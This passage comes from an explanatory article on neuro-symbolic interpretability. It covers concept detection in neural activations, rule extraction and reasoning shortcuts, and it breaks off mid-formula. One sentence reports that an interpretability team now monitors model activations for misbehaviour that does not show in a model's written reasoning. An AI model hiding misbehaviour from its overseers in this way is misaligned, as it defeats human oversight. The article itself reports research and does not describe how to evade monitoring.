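# Linking Learned Concepts to Symbolic Rules to Make Neural Networks Transparent and Controllable

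## Concepts, rules and the argument for linking them

Neuro-symbolic AI research combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbols and logical rules, which people can write down and read. Part of this research concerns *concepts*, which are properties that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "red light" in a street photograph or "making a threat" in a message. Some of the internal patterns that neural networks form during training correspond to concepts. If researchers can find those patterns and tie them to logical rules, people might be able to see why a network gave a particular output, and to change its behaviour by changing a concept or a rule.

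Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate the idea with a simplified driving task. A dashboard camera supplies an image, and the car has to stop or go. A neural network detects concepts in the image, among them "red light" and "pedestrian", and a rule turns them into the decision:

stop ← red light ∨ pedestrian

The arrow means "if" and the symbol ∨ means "or", so the car must stop if there is a red light, a pedestrian, or both. A one-way "if" does not specify what the car does on an empty road with a green light. Marconato and colleagues therefore use the two-way form, in which the car stops if and only if at least one of the two concepts is present.

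### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network is a sequence of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by *weights*, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's *activations*, and the unit that holds one of them is a *neuron*. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes explicit rules for the network, such as one for stopping at red lights. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) says that researchers know the mathematics of the trained network exactly but do not know why it produces the behaviour they see.

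*Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of symbolic explanation methods by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, gives three reasons why deep networks are hard to explain. Their knowledge is spread across many parameters instead of being held in a small set of rules. Their many nonlinear steps feed into one another, so a local change can have effects that are hard to foresee. And a large network can rely on correlations that predict the right answer but mean nothing to its users. For instance, a driving network might do well on its training images by responding to the brake lights of the car ahead and hardly at all to the traffic signal.

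The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, but for years this seemed nearly hopeless. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence, and that ordinary architectural faults and weak tools had made the early image models look tangled. Two other 2026 studies lend this view some support in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large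 dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That does not make the whole network readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a language model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) for its predictions to stay nearly the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person may understand every part of a computation and still have far too many parts to follow. Rules are attractive because they can have few parts, as with the driving rule, which has three symbols.

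### Concepts and their representations

"Red light" can refer to a property of the street scene, a pattern inside the network, or a score the network computes. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) separates these meanings with a few definitions. A concept is a function c that gives every possible input x a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means the property is absent and 1 means it is present. The network f is split at a chosen layer into h, which computes the activations from the input, and g, which computes the output from the activations, so f(x) = g(h(x)).

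Reading the concept off the network then means finding a function e for which e(h(x)) is close to c(x). Kůr and colleagues build e in two steps. The first extracts the *concept representation*, the part of the activations that stands for the concept, and the second turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The representation may be one neuron's activation, a vector, or a map over the regions of an image. A vector or map can carry more information than the score that people see.

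*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of concept explanation, sorts the methods for finding such representations by whether they explain single neurons or whole layers. For whole layers, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a concept from the activations. One system in the survey then applies a set of axioms to its probes' results. If the probes find both "long train" and "freight train" in the activations, the axiom LongFreightTrain ← LongTrain ∧ FreightTrain (∧ means "and") explains the conclusion "long freight train".

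### Rules and truth degrees

The train axiom and the driving rule are both *propositional*. A propositional rule connects whole statements, such as "there is a pedestrian", with "and", "or", "not" and "if". It cannot refer to individual things, so "pedestrian" is true or false of the image as a whole, whether the image shows one person or thirty.

A *first-order* rule has variables that stand for objects, and can express properties of those objects and relations between them. Stan and colleagues give a medical example: for every x, if x has diabetes and x is pregnant, then x is at high risk. A first-order driving rule might require the car to stop if some x is a pedestrian and is in the car's path. The propositional rule above would also stop the car for someone standing on the pavement. To apply the first-order rule, the network has to pick out separate objects and work out where each one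 is, which is harder than scoring an image for two properties.

Classical logic allows only true and false, while networks produce graded scores. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. Applying the rule requires a version of "or" that works on such numbers. One can treat them as *truth degrees*, numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly a concept or formula holds. In Łukasiewicz logic, one of several "fuzzy" logics, "or" adds the two degrees and caps the sum at 1, so "red light or pedestrian" is fully true. One can also keep them as probabilities. If the two concepts are independent, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.

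The choice hardly matters here, but when both scores are 0.5, the Łukasiewicz degree is still 1 and the probability is only 0.75. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, make the same point with a rule that happiness requires a coffee or a publication. Half of each fully satisfies the fuzzy version. The methods agree again once every concept is definitely true or false, but during training the scores are mostly in between.

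De Smet and De Raedt also say that the field has no generally accepted formal definition. They propose one based on a logic and a belief. The logic determines which combinations of truth values satisfy a formula, and the belief, usually supplied by a neural network, gives each combination a weight. Neuro-symbolic inference multiplies the logic's value for each combination by that weight and adds up the products. The driving system fits this definition. Marconato and colleagues call such systems *neuro-symbolic predictors*. In these systems, a neural *concept extractor* predicts the concepts, and an *inference layer* uses the rule to derive the output from them.

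### The argument and the four claims inside it

Lee and colleagues argue for linking concepts and rules in both directions. Concepts are natural building blocks for complex rules, so a user who knows which concepts a network uses for an input knows what information went into the output. If one could also extract *all* the relevant concepts and the causal relations among them, one could generate explanations in logic or plain language that faithfully reflect how the network decides. In the other direction, a symbolic reasoner could use the concepts to intervene in the network, so that people could debug it by modifying its concepts. Lee and colleagues close their survey by predicting that neural models and symbolic rules will be more tightly integrated through concept representations, which would make the models more transparent and easier to control.

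This is a forecast, and most of the methods in the survey find concepts without attaching any rules to them. The condition about extracting all relevant concepts and their causal relations is also a large one. It helps to break the argument into the claims that it needs:

1. People can read concepts from a network's activations.
2. The network's output depends on those concepts through a rule.
3. Each concept means what its name says.
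4. Changing a concept or a rule changes the network's behaviour as the rule predicts.

A probe can detect "red light" in the driving network with high accuracy even if the network's decision doesn't depend on that information. Lee and colleagues themselves point out that researchers train a probe separately from the network, so the probe may have found a mere correlation between the activations and the concept, and the network may use other features.

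The output can also follow from the right rule when a concept has the wrong meaning. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving system whose "red light" concept switches on for both red lights and pedestrians. Since both call for stopping, every decision is correct, and accuracy on the training images doesn't reveal the problem. But when the system stops for someone on a crossing, it gives "red light" as the reason. The fault lies in *grounding*, the match between a symbol in a rule and what the network detects for it. Researchers call this kind of solution a *reasoning shortcut*.

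Badly grounded concepts do the most damage when someone reuses them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives the example of an autonomous ambulance that reuses the car's concepts with a new rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its "red light" concept partly detects pedestrians, the new rule also permits it to ignore pedestrians.

If a system computes its output only from the concepts and the rule, setting "pedestrian" to 1 by hand makes the car stop. This control follows from how the system is built, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. If researchers extracted the rule from a trained network, they do need to test whether changing the concept changes the network's output, because the rule may match the network's outputs on every test image even though the network computes them in some other way. Even in a system built to use the rule, an engineer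 who edits the rule for red lights gets the intended behaviour only if the "red light" concept correctly identifies red lights.

Marconato and colleagues make a similar distinction among the benefits of neuro-symbolic predictors. A predictor can comply with the rules even when its concepts are poorly grounded, because a strict inference layer will never output "go" while its own "pedestrian" concept is on. Interpretability, safe reuse and formal verification depend on good grounding. A proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" applies to the symbol, and it covers people in the road only to the extent that the symbol is grounded correctly.

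### Older roots, and three ways for symbols to enter

People wanted to see the reasons for a machine's conclusions before deep learning existed. According to Michel--Delétie and Sarker's *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, rule-based approaches dominated AI from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. The best-known examples were expert systems such as Dendral, for chemistry, and MYCIN, for medicine, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules. MYCIN could show a doctor which rules had led to a diagnosis. Such systems were transparent but brittle, and they worked poorly in noisy, complicated settings. Grounding was also easier for them than for any neural network, because the facts came from people who knew what the words meant, such as the doctor who described the patient to MYCIN.

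In the 1990s researchers began to move rules in and out of neural networks. KBANN, which Towell and Shavlik published in 1994, inserted simple if-then rules into a network and extracted rules from it after training. In 1999 Garcez and Zaverucha introduced CILP, which combined logic programming with backpropagation, the standard method for training networks. The success of deep learning overshadowed this work in the 2010s. Interest returned when networks began to be used in decisions that people wanted explained. Stan and colleagues point to 2016 in particular, when the European Union adopted its data protection regulation and the US defence research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI.

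Stan and colleagues classify the field into three routes, two of which are still extraction and insertion. In *extraction*, researchers leave the trained network f unchanged and derive a symbolic description, such as a rule set or a decision tree, whose outputs approximate those of f. This does not guarantee that the network itself works by the rules, so researchers measure *fidelity*, or how often the extracted rules give the same output as the network. In *injection*, or insertion, the rules act during training. Researchers usually minimise L + λL_sym, where L is the ordinary training error, L_sym measures how badly the network violates the rules, and λ sets how much the violations count. This penalty encourages compliance but does not guarantee it, and a high λ can reduce accuracy if the rules are incomplete or wrong. *Hybrid* systems build the symbolic step into the forward pass, the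 computation from input to output, so the rule is part of how the system reaches its answer. The driving system with a strict inference layer is a hybrid, and its shortcut shows that a built-in rule does not by itself determine what the concepts mean.

Of the 273 studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, 79 (about 29%) belong to extraction, 71 (26%) to injection and 123 (45%) to hybrids. Extraction accounted for 37 studies in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to June 2025, while injection rose from 18 to 42 and hybrids from 46 to 69. These counts come from selected English-language journals and conferences, and they measure how much was published on each approach, not how well it worked. Stan and colleagues warn that their search could miss work on concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named concepts and then compute the output from them, because papers on these models may not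 use words like "symbolic" or "logic". Experts added 11 studies by hand during peer review to fill gaps in the search.

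## Finding concepts in a network's activations

To find concepts, researchers can start with a part of the network, such as one neuron, and ask which concept describes the inputs that activate it. They can also start with a concept, such as "red light", and look for the part of the activations that separates examples of it from everything else. The two searches can give different results. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active for both tigers and cars. A search that starts from "tiger" will find this neuron, but one that starts from the neuron won't arrive at "tiger", because cars activate it too.

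### Naming single neurons

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search from neuron to name for image networks. Their method takes a trained network and a collection of labelled images, and gives each unit a best-fitting concept and a score. A *unit* here is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image, so its activations form a map. The images carried labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of the labels marked the exact pixels. For each unit, the procedure is:

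1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the regions above the threshold. These regions are the unit's *mask*.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept's label, and divide by the number that lie in at least one of them. Both counts run over all the images. The result is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.

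For example, a unit might be compared with the concept "traffic light" on two street images. In the first, the unit's mask covers 30 pixels and the label covers 40, with 25 in common, so the union is 45 pixels. The second image has no traffic light, but the unit responds to 15 pixels of a shop sign. Across both images, the intersection is 25 pixels and the union is 60, so the IoU is 25/60, or about 0.42.

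Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since a mask and a label that each cover 50 pixels need to share only four. They therefore asked people whether the labels fitted the image regions that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some of the automatic labels were rejected because the method can only pick names from the labelled collection. For example, it labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

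Bau and colleagues found that single neurons in a layer of AlexNet matched nameable concepts far better than arbitrary blends of those neurons did. They tested this because, with over a thousand concepts to choose from, any blend might have matched one. They applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 units, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though a rotation loses no information and the rest of the network can undo it and give exactly the same outputs.

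A single concept often describes a neuron imprecisely, so in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for Boolean formulas over concepts. Their search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It extends each of these with "and", "or" or "not" and another concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. In a scene-recognition network, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula that included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. A rule that used this unit to detect bullrings could therefore mistake tennis courts for them.

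The search can miss the best formula because it drops candidates early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduced an algorithm that always finds it. The larger problem with the 2020 results is that the formulas fit poorly. An IoU of 0.099 means that about nine-tenths of the combined area is unmatched. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones.

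A formula of this kind is also a rule about when a neuron fires, but it doesn't describe how the network uses the neuron's output. A neuron that is easy to describe may be a bad sign. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One of its neurons was active mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the model towards "contradiction". The better a formula fitted a neuron, the *less* accurate this model was while that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, accuracy was higher when the formula fitted better (0.31). The formulas were readable in both cases, but in the language model they often described crude shortcuts.

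### Starting from the concept

Lee and colleagues describe a method by Kim and colleagues for searching in the other direction, called *concept activation vectors*. To find "striped", one feeds the network images with and without stripes and records the activations h(x) at a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. If a layer had only two neurons, with activations near (3, 1) for striped images and (1, 1) for plain ones, the boundary would be the line where the first activation equals 2, and v would be (1, 0).

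The next step tests how the output responds when the activations of zebra images move a small distance ε along that direction, v. The rest of the network, g, computes its output from h(x) + εv. If the score for "zebra" rises for 80 of 100 zebra images, "striped" has a positive influence on 80% of them. The result depends partly on which images served as the negative examples. Lee and colleagues mention a variant that averages the activations of the positive examples to avoid this.

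Probing is a similar method. In language models, researchers typically train a probe to predict a linguistic property, such as the tense or length of a sentence, from a layer's activations, and then measure its accuracy on new sentences. Training a probe takes little compute and leaves the network unchanged. The probe's outputs can also serve as facts for other systems, such as an ontology (a formal set of axioms, like the one about freight trains) or safety rules for a language model.

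A higher score along a concept's direction doesn't always mean more of the concept, so the score may not work as a truth degree. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the activations. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. These vectors were optimised to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary concept vectors do. Hewitt grants that linear probes and steering work well in practice, but a researcher who wants to use distance along a vector to measure how striped something is still has to check that this works for that vector.

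### Detecting a concept and using it

An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept the probe detects. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. In *ablation*, they switch off a neuron or subtract the part of the activations that lies along a concept's vector. If the output changes, something in the removed part mattered. Lee and colleagues describe an image generator that produced pictures with fewer trees after the units for "tree" were removed.

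*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from another input. In a study described by Lee and colleagues, Finlayson and colleagues gave a language model a sentence with a singular subject and set one neuron to the value it would have with a plural subject. They then measured how far the model's prediction moved towards the plural verb. For the driving network, one could take two images that differ only in the colour of the traffic light and copy the suspected "red light" activation from the red-light run into the other. If the decision flips from "go" to "stop", the network uses that activation, at least in this scene. Patching has an advantage over ablation here because the neuron may never be zero on such images, so setting it to zero may change the output only because the activations are unusual.

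The result is harder to interpret when switching off a neuron changes nothing. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. The model may therefore still use the neuron, since other neurons supply the same information.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the usual working cycle in three stages. Researchers split the network into parts (decomposition), propose what each part does (description), and test the proposal with interventions (validation). Network dissection and probing cover only the first two stages.

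### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept vectors find only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. Sparse autoencoders can find concepts without a predefined list. They also don't rely on the single neuron, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) called an unnatural unit for human understanding.

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of activations, computes a longer vector a of feature activations, and rebuilds x from it:

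a = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Va + c

W and V are weight matrices, b and c are vectors of constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ∑aᵢ. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises active features, so most features are zero on any one input. Another common design drops the second term and keeps only the k largest features. The features have no names in either design, so a person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description.

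The reconstruction is imperfect, and the loss can be large. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a leading autoencoder's reconstruction into a single layer of a language model usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough extrapolation in a forum post about the autoencoders of 2024, but it means that the features of that time left out much of what the model was using.

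Two further faults matter more for rules. The first is *feature splitting*, in which a concept with one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower features in a larger one. "Traffic light" might become separate features for red lights, green lights and lights at night. All of these are valid, but the concepts a rule can use then depend on the dictionary's size.

*Feature absorption* makes a feature miss some examples of its concept. Suppose that one feature stands for "traffic light" and another for "red light". Both should be active on a red light, but training penalizes each active feature. The penalty is lower if the red-light feature also reconstructs the traffic-light part of the activation and the general feature stays off. The general feature then detects most traffic lights but misses red ones. A rule that slows a car when the "traffic light" feature is active would therefore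 fail at red lights, where slowing down matters most.

Adding features can't always fix this. Zhang and colleagues point out that a feature in the formula above is on for everything on one side of a flat boundary. One feature can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. A group of features that must all be on can mark out a more complicated region, but that region never has dents or holes. If other examples lie among the concept's own, no finite group of features can separate them. This problem tends to affect hierarchies, where a narrow concept must be distinguished from the rest of a broader one.

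Another weakness of the written descriptions is that they cover when a feature fires but not what it does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead used the weights to compute which output tokens each feature promotes. They called a feature semantic if its top tokens belonged together, such as "ice", "chilled" and "freezer". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met this criterion, though that share depends on cut-offs they set by inspection.

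They then ablated 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most, in the larger of those two models and in Llama 3.1. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature of the same strength at the same position. Removing the semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing the comparison feature did in 88% to 100% of the pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. This is good causal evidence for the semantic features, at least when they are strongly active. The other features may serve different functions, such as directing the model's attention to particular words, which a summary of the texts that activate them could easily miss.

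### The return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups returned to studying neurons, with better tools and newer models. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it studied, even by its most generous measure. In the October 2026 essay, Cammarata estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of *neuron poles* have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron's positive and negative activations are treated as separate poles because they may do different things. In the old image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

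Cammarata calls the language-model audits preliminary and warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for sea voyages and steam engines. Even the cat-and-car neuron turned out to have a single function. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

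*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim more rigorously on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations, where the meaning is clearest. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. A concept detector in use shouldn't be expected to reach 95% accuracy, because random text is an easy contrast. For example, telling red traffic lights from brake lights is harder than telling them from random street scenes.

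Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's computation instead of what makes it fire. They used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel or about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's inputs mix software with scripture, and an automatic description of them doesn't mention "John", but its effect is simply to add "John". Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare.

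*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most, captured the network's function more completely than its neurons did and were easier for people to understand. This is compatible with the 2017 rotation test, which found AlexNet's neurons more interpretable than random directions but did not compare them with principal components.

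Other critics doubt how much the new results show. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of leading models is understood. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts the tests cover, since one purpose of interpretability is to catch behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. That objection applies to every method above, because each uses a finite set of examples to name a concept.

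A trained classifier is usually still the better detector when the concept is known in advance. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Steering the models' behaviour with the neurons worked about as well as with trained methods.

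Anthropic, one of the main sponsors of the more ambitious goal of listing all of a network's concepts, has made that goal a lower priority. Its interpretability team used to focus on decomposing models completely into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that doesn't show in its written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

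### What a rule needs from a concept detector

A rule such as "stop if red light or pedestrian" needs a stable on/off value for each concept. Activations are graded, so someone has to choose a threshold, and that choice can change the concept. For example, lowering the threshold for the *Titanic* neuron makes it detect other ships and steam engines as well as the *Titanic*. The threshold also has to keep working on new inputs. Network dissection sets it using the images in its collection, and the same threshold might select something else in night-time photographs.

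The concept also needs the correct name, and Zhang and colleagues provide terms for how well a name fits a unit. A unit *detects* a concept if it is on for every example, even if it is also on for other things. It *separates* the concept if it is on for every example and nothing else in the data. A "pedestrian" unit that is also on for lampposts detects pedestrians without separating them, and the car will stop too often. A unit with an absorption hole is off for some examples, so it doesn't detect its concept, and the car may fail to stop. Names based on a neuron's output need particular care. The "John" neuron is named for the word it promotes, so a rule that treats it as a sign that the input mentions someone called John will misfire on text about password crackers.

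The concept must also be causally relevant if the rule is supposed to explain the network's own decision, and ablation or patching has to show that the decision depends on it. An alarm that stops the car whenever a probe detects a pedestrian doesn't need a causally relevant concept, because it acts directly on the probe's output. It works even if pedestrians have no effect on the driving network's decisions, provided that the probe detects them.

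## Extracting rules from trained networks

Researchers use rule extraction to find a logical formula that describes how a network's output depends on the concepts they can read from its activations. The most complete experiments used small image classifiers for invented categories, so the researchers knew the correct rules and could compare them with the extracted ones. More recent work applies the idea to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

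### Justifying a classifier's output

The axiom about long freight trains comes from de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*. Their data were computer-generated drawings of trains, which differ in the number, size and shape of the wagons and in the geometric figures inside them. They defined three types of train, A, B and C, and trained one classifier to recognise each. Each classifier learned from 25,000 drawings, labelled only by type, and reached about 99% accuracy on 10,000 others.

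De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also wrote an ontology that defines the types in more familiar terms. A wagon with a circle in it is a passenger car, and a wagon with other figures in it is a freight wagon. A train with at least two freight wagons is a freight train, and a train with at least three wagons, or two long ones, is a long train. For type B, the important axioms are:

LongFreightTrain ← LongTrain ∧ FreightTrain

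TypeB ← PassengerTrain ∨ LongFreightTrain

*Mapping networks* connected the classifier to the ontology, each acting as a probe for one concept on the classifier's later layers. Some had two small hidden layers, so they could detect concepts that no flat boundary separates. Each needed only 800 labelled drawings for training and 200 more for choosing between network designs. With so few examples, the mapping networks usually did better than image classifiers that learned the same concepts directly from the drawings.

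In one example, the classifier for type B correctly accepts a drawing. The mapping networks detect "long train" and "freight train" but not "passenger train". A *reasoner*, a program that works out what follows from a set of axioms and facts, then searches for a minimal set from which "type B" follows. It returns the two detected concepts and the two axioms above. Because the train is long and a freight train, it is a long freight train, and therefore type B. The ontology alone would not have shown whether the drawing was of a passenger train or a long freight train.

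De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite produced justifications for 1,000 drawings of each type. For 94.2% of the type B drawings, 90.6% of type C and 85.5% of type A, every justification used only correctly detected concepts. For most of the remaining type A drawings, the reasoner found both correct and incorrect justifications. A justification counts as correct if its concepts are true of the drawing, even if the classifier did not use them. The reasoner starts from the classifier's output and searches for support for it. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare this to a person rationalising a choice when asked about it, and they describe the justifications as plausible accounts of how the network might have reached its results.

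There is some evidence that the classifiers use these concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried to read 11 concepts from each classifier. They had the most success with concepts that help determine the classifier's train type, and they could not read "has an open-roofed car", which is irrelevant to all three types, from any classifier. However, they could read "long train" from the classifier for type C, whose definition does not depend on length. Most type C trains in the data were long, so the classifier had probably learned this correlation.

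Some concepts were also spread more widely through the network than others. For the type A classifier, a mapping network could detect an empty train with 99.4% accuracy from two of the 10,480 available activations. For the type B classifier, the smallest set of activations the search found for "has a freight wagon" contained 2,374.

### Learning the rules from activations

Writing an ontology requires someone to know how the outputs relate to the concepts. Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, replaced the ontology with a program that learns these relations. They used the same drawings and three classifiers, one for each type. Fulde (2023), in a review also titled *Looking Inside the Black-Box*, describes the procedure:

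1. Mapping networks record which concepts they detect in each of 3,000 drawings. Only mapping networks with at least 90% accuracy take part.
2. The classifier's own outputs divide the drawings into positive and negative examples of its type.
3. An induction program searches for a formula over the concepts that holds for the positive examples and fails for the negative ones. It prefers short formulas.

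Ferreira and colleagues ran this 20 times with 11 concepts. The most common results were:

TypeA ↔ WarTrain ∨ EmptyTrain

TypeB ↔ (FreightTrain ∧ LongTrain) ∨ (PassengerTrain ∧ ¬EmptyTrain)

TypeC ↔ MixedTrain ∨ RuralTrain

(¬ means "not" and ↔ means "if and only if".) The formulas for A and C match the original ontology. The formula for B has an unnecessary condition, since a passenger train has figures in its wagons, so it can't be empty. The condition may still help when a mapping network makes a mistake. According to Fulde, a definition used only three of the 11 concepts on average.

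Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, give the fidelity of the learned rules when the mapping networks supply the concepts. They also repeated the experiment with other sets of concepts:

| Concepts available to the program | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 concepts about trains and wagons | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| 6 concepts about whole trains | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
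| 10 concepts about wagons | 94.6% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| 5 concepts that leave out necessary information | 50.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% |

The choice of concepts changed the explanation even when fidelity stayed high. With concepts about wagons, the program learned this rule for type A:

TypeA ↔ (PassengerCar ∨ ¬FreightWagon) ∧ (ReinforcedCar ∨ ¬PassengerCar)

A train with a passenger car must have a reinforced car, and a train without a passenger car must have no freight wagon. This rule is close to "war train or empty train", because the ontology defines a war train as one with a reinforced car and a passenger car. It is much harder to read, although both describe the same classifier.

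If the available concepts are inadequate, the rule can be useless. In the last row of the table, the program's best definition of type A was that every train belongs to it, which matched the classifier on about half of the drawings. Leite and colleagues also tried 20 random sets of five concepts and got an average fidelity of 72.6%. Users can at least take low fidelity as a sign that a relevant concept may be missing.

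Photographs are harder than these drawings because nobody has a complete list of the relevant concepts. Ferreira dos Santos (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representations in CNNs from Concepts to Relations to Rules*, uses network dissection to find concepts in image classifiers, takes relations between those concepts from a common-sense knowledge database, and then learns rules. The test images include photographs of people performing everyday actions. Logic Explained Networks learn rules of their own but can also describe another network's decisions, according to *Neuro Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*.

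### Naming neurons by deduction

Researchers can apply the same kind of search to a single neuron, using inputs that activate it as positive examples and inputs that do not as negative examples. In *concept induction*, a symbolic reasoner uses background knowledge to find a description that covers the positive examples but not the negative ones. *What can knowledge graph alignment gain with Neuro-Symbolic learning approaches?* (2023) describes this as attaching formal knowledge to neural activations.

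Suppose a neuron is active for drawings labelled "wagon with a hexagon" and "wagon with a diamond", and inactive for circles and empty wagons. If the background knowledge includes the axiom that wagons with either figure are freight wagons, the reasoner can name the neuron "freight wagon" even though no drawing has that label. Network dissection can't do this because it is limited to the labels in its collection.

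*Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) outlined how to use large public ontologies to explain the classifications of a whole network. It reported preliminary experiments and proposed explaining hidden neurons later. Dalal, Hitzler and colleagues have since used concept induction to label hidden neurons.

If the axioms and image labels are right, deduction ensures that a neuron's name fits the examples, but not that the neuron responds to the same property on new inputs. The neuron in the example might respond to straight edges, so it would also be active for a house. The name therefore needs testing on images that weren't used to choose it.

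### Rules for attention in language models

In a classifier, the rules connect concepts to a final decision. A language model has many intermediate steps to explain as well, and most of them involve relations between words at different places in a text. Transformers handle these relations in *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's position to another. At position t, a head computes

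yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ W xᵢ

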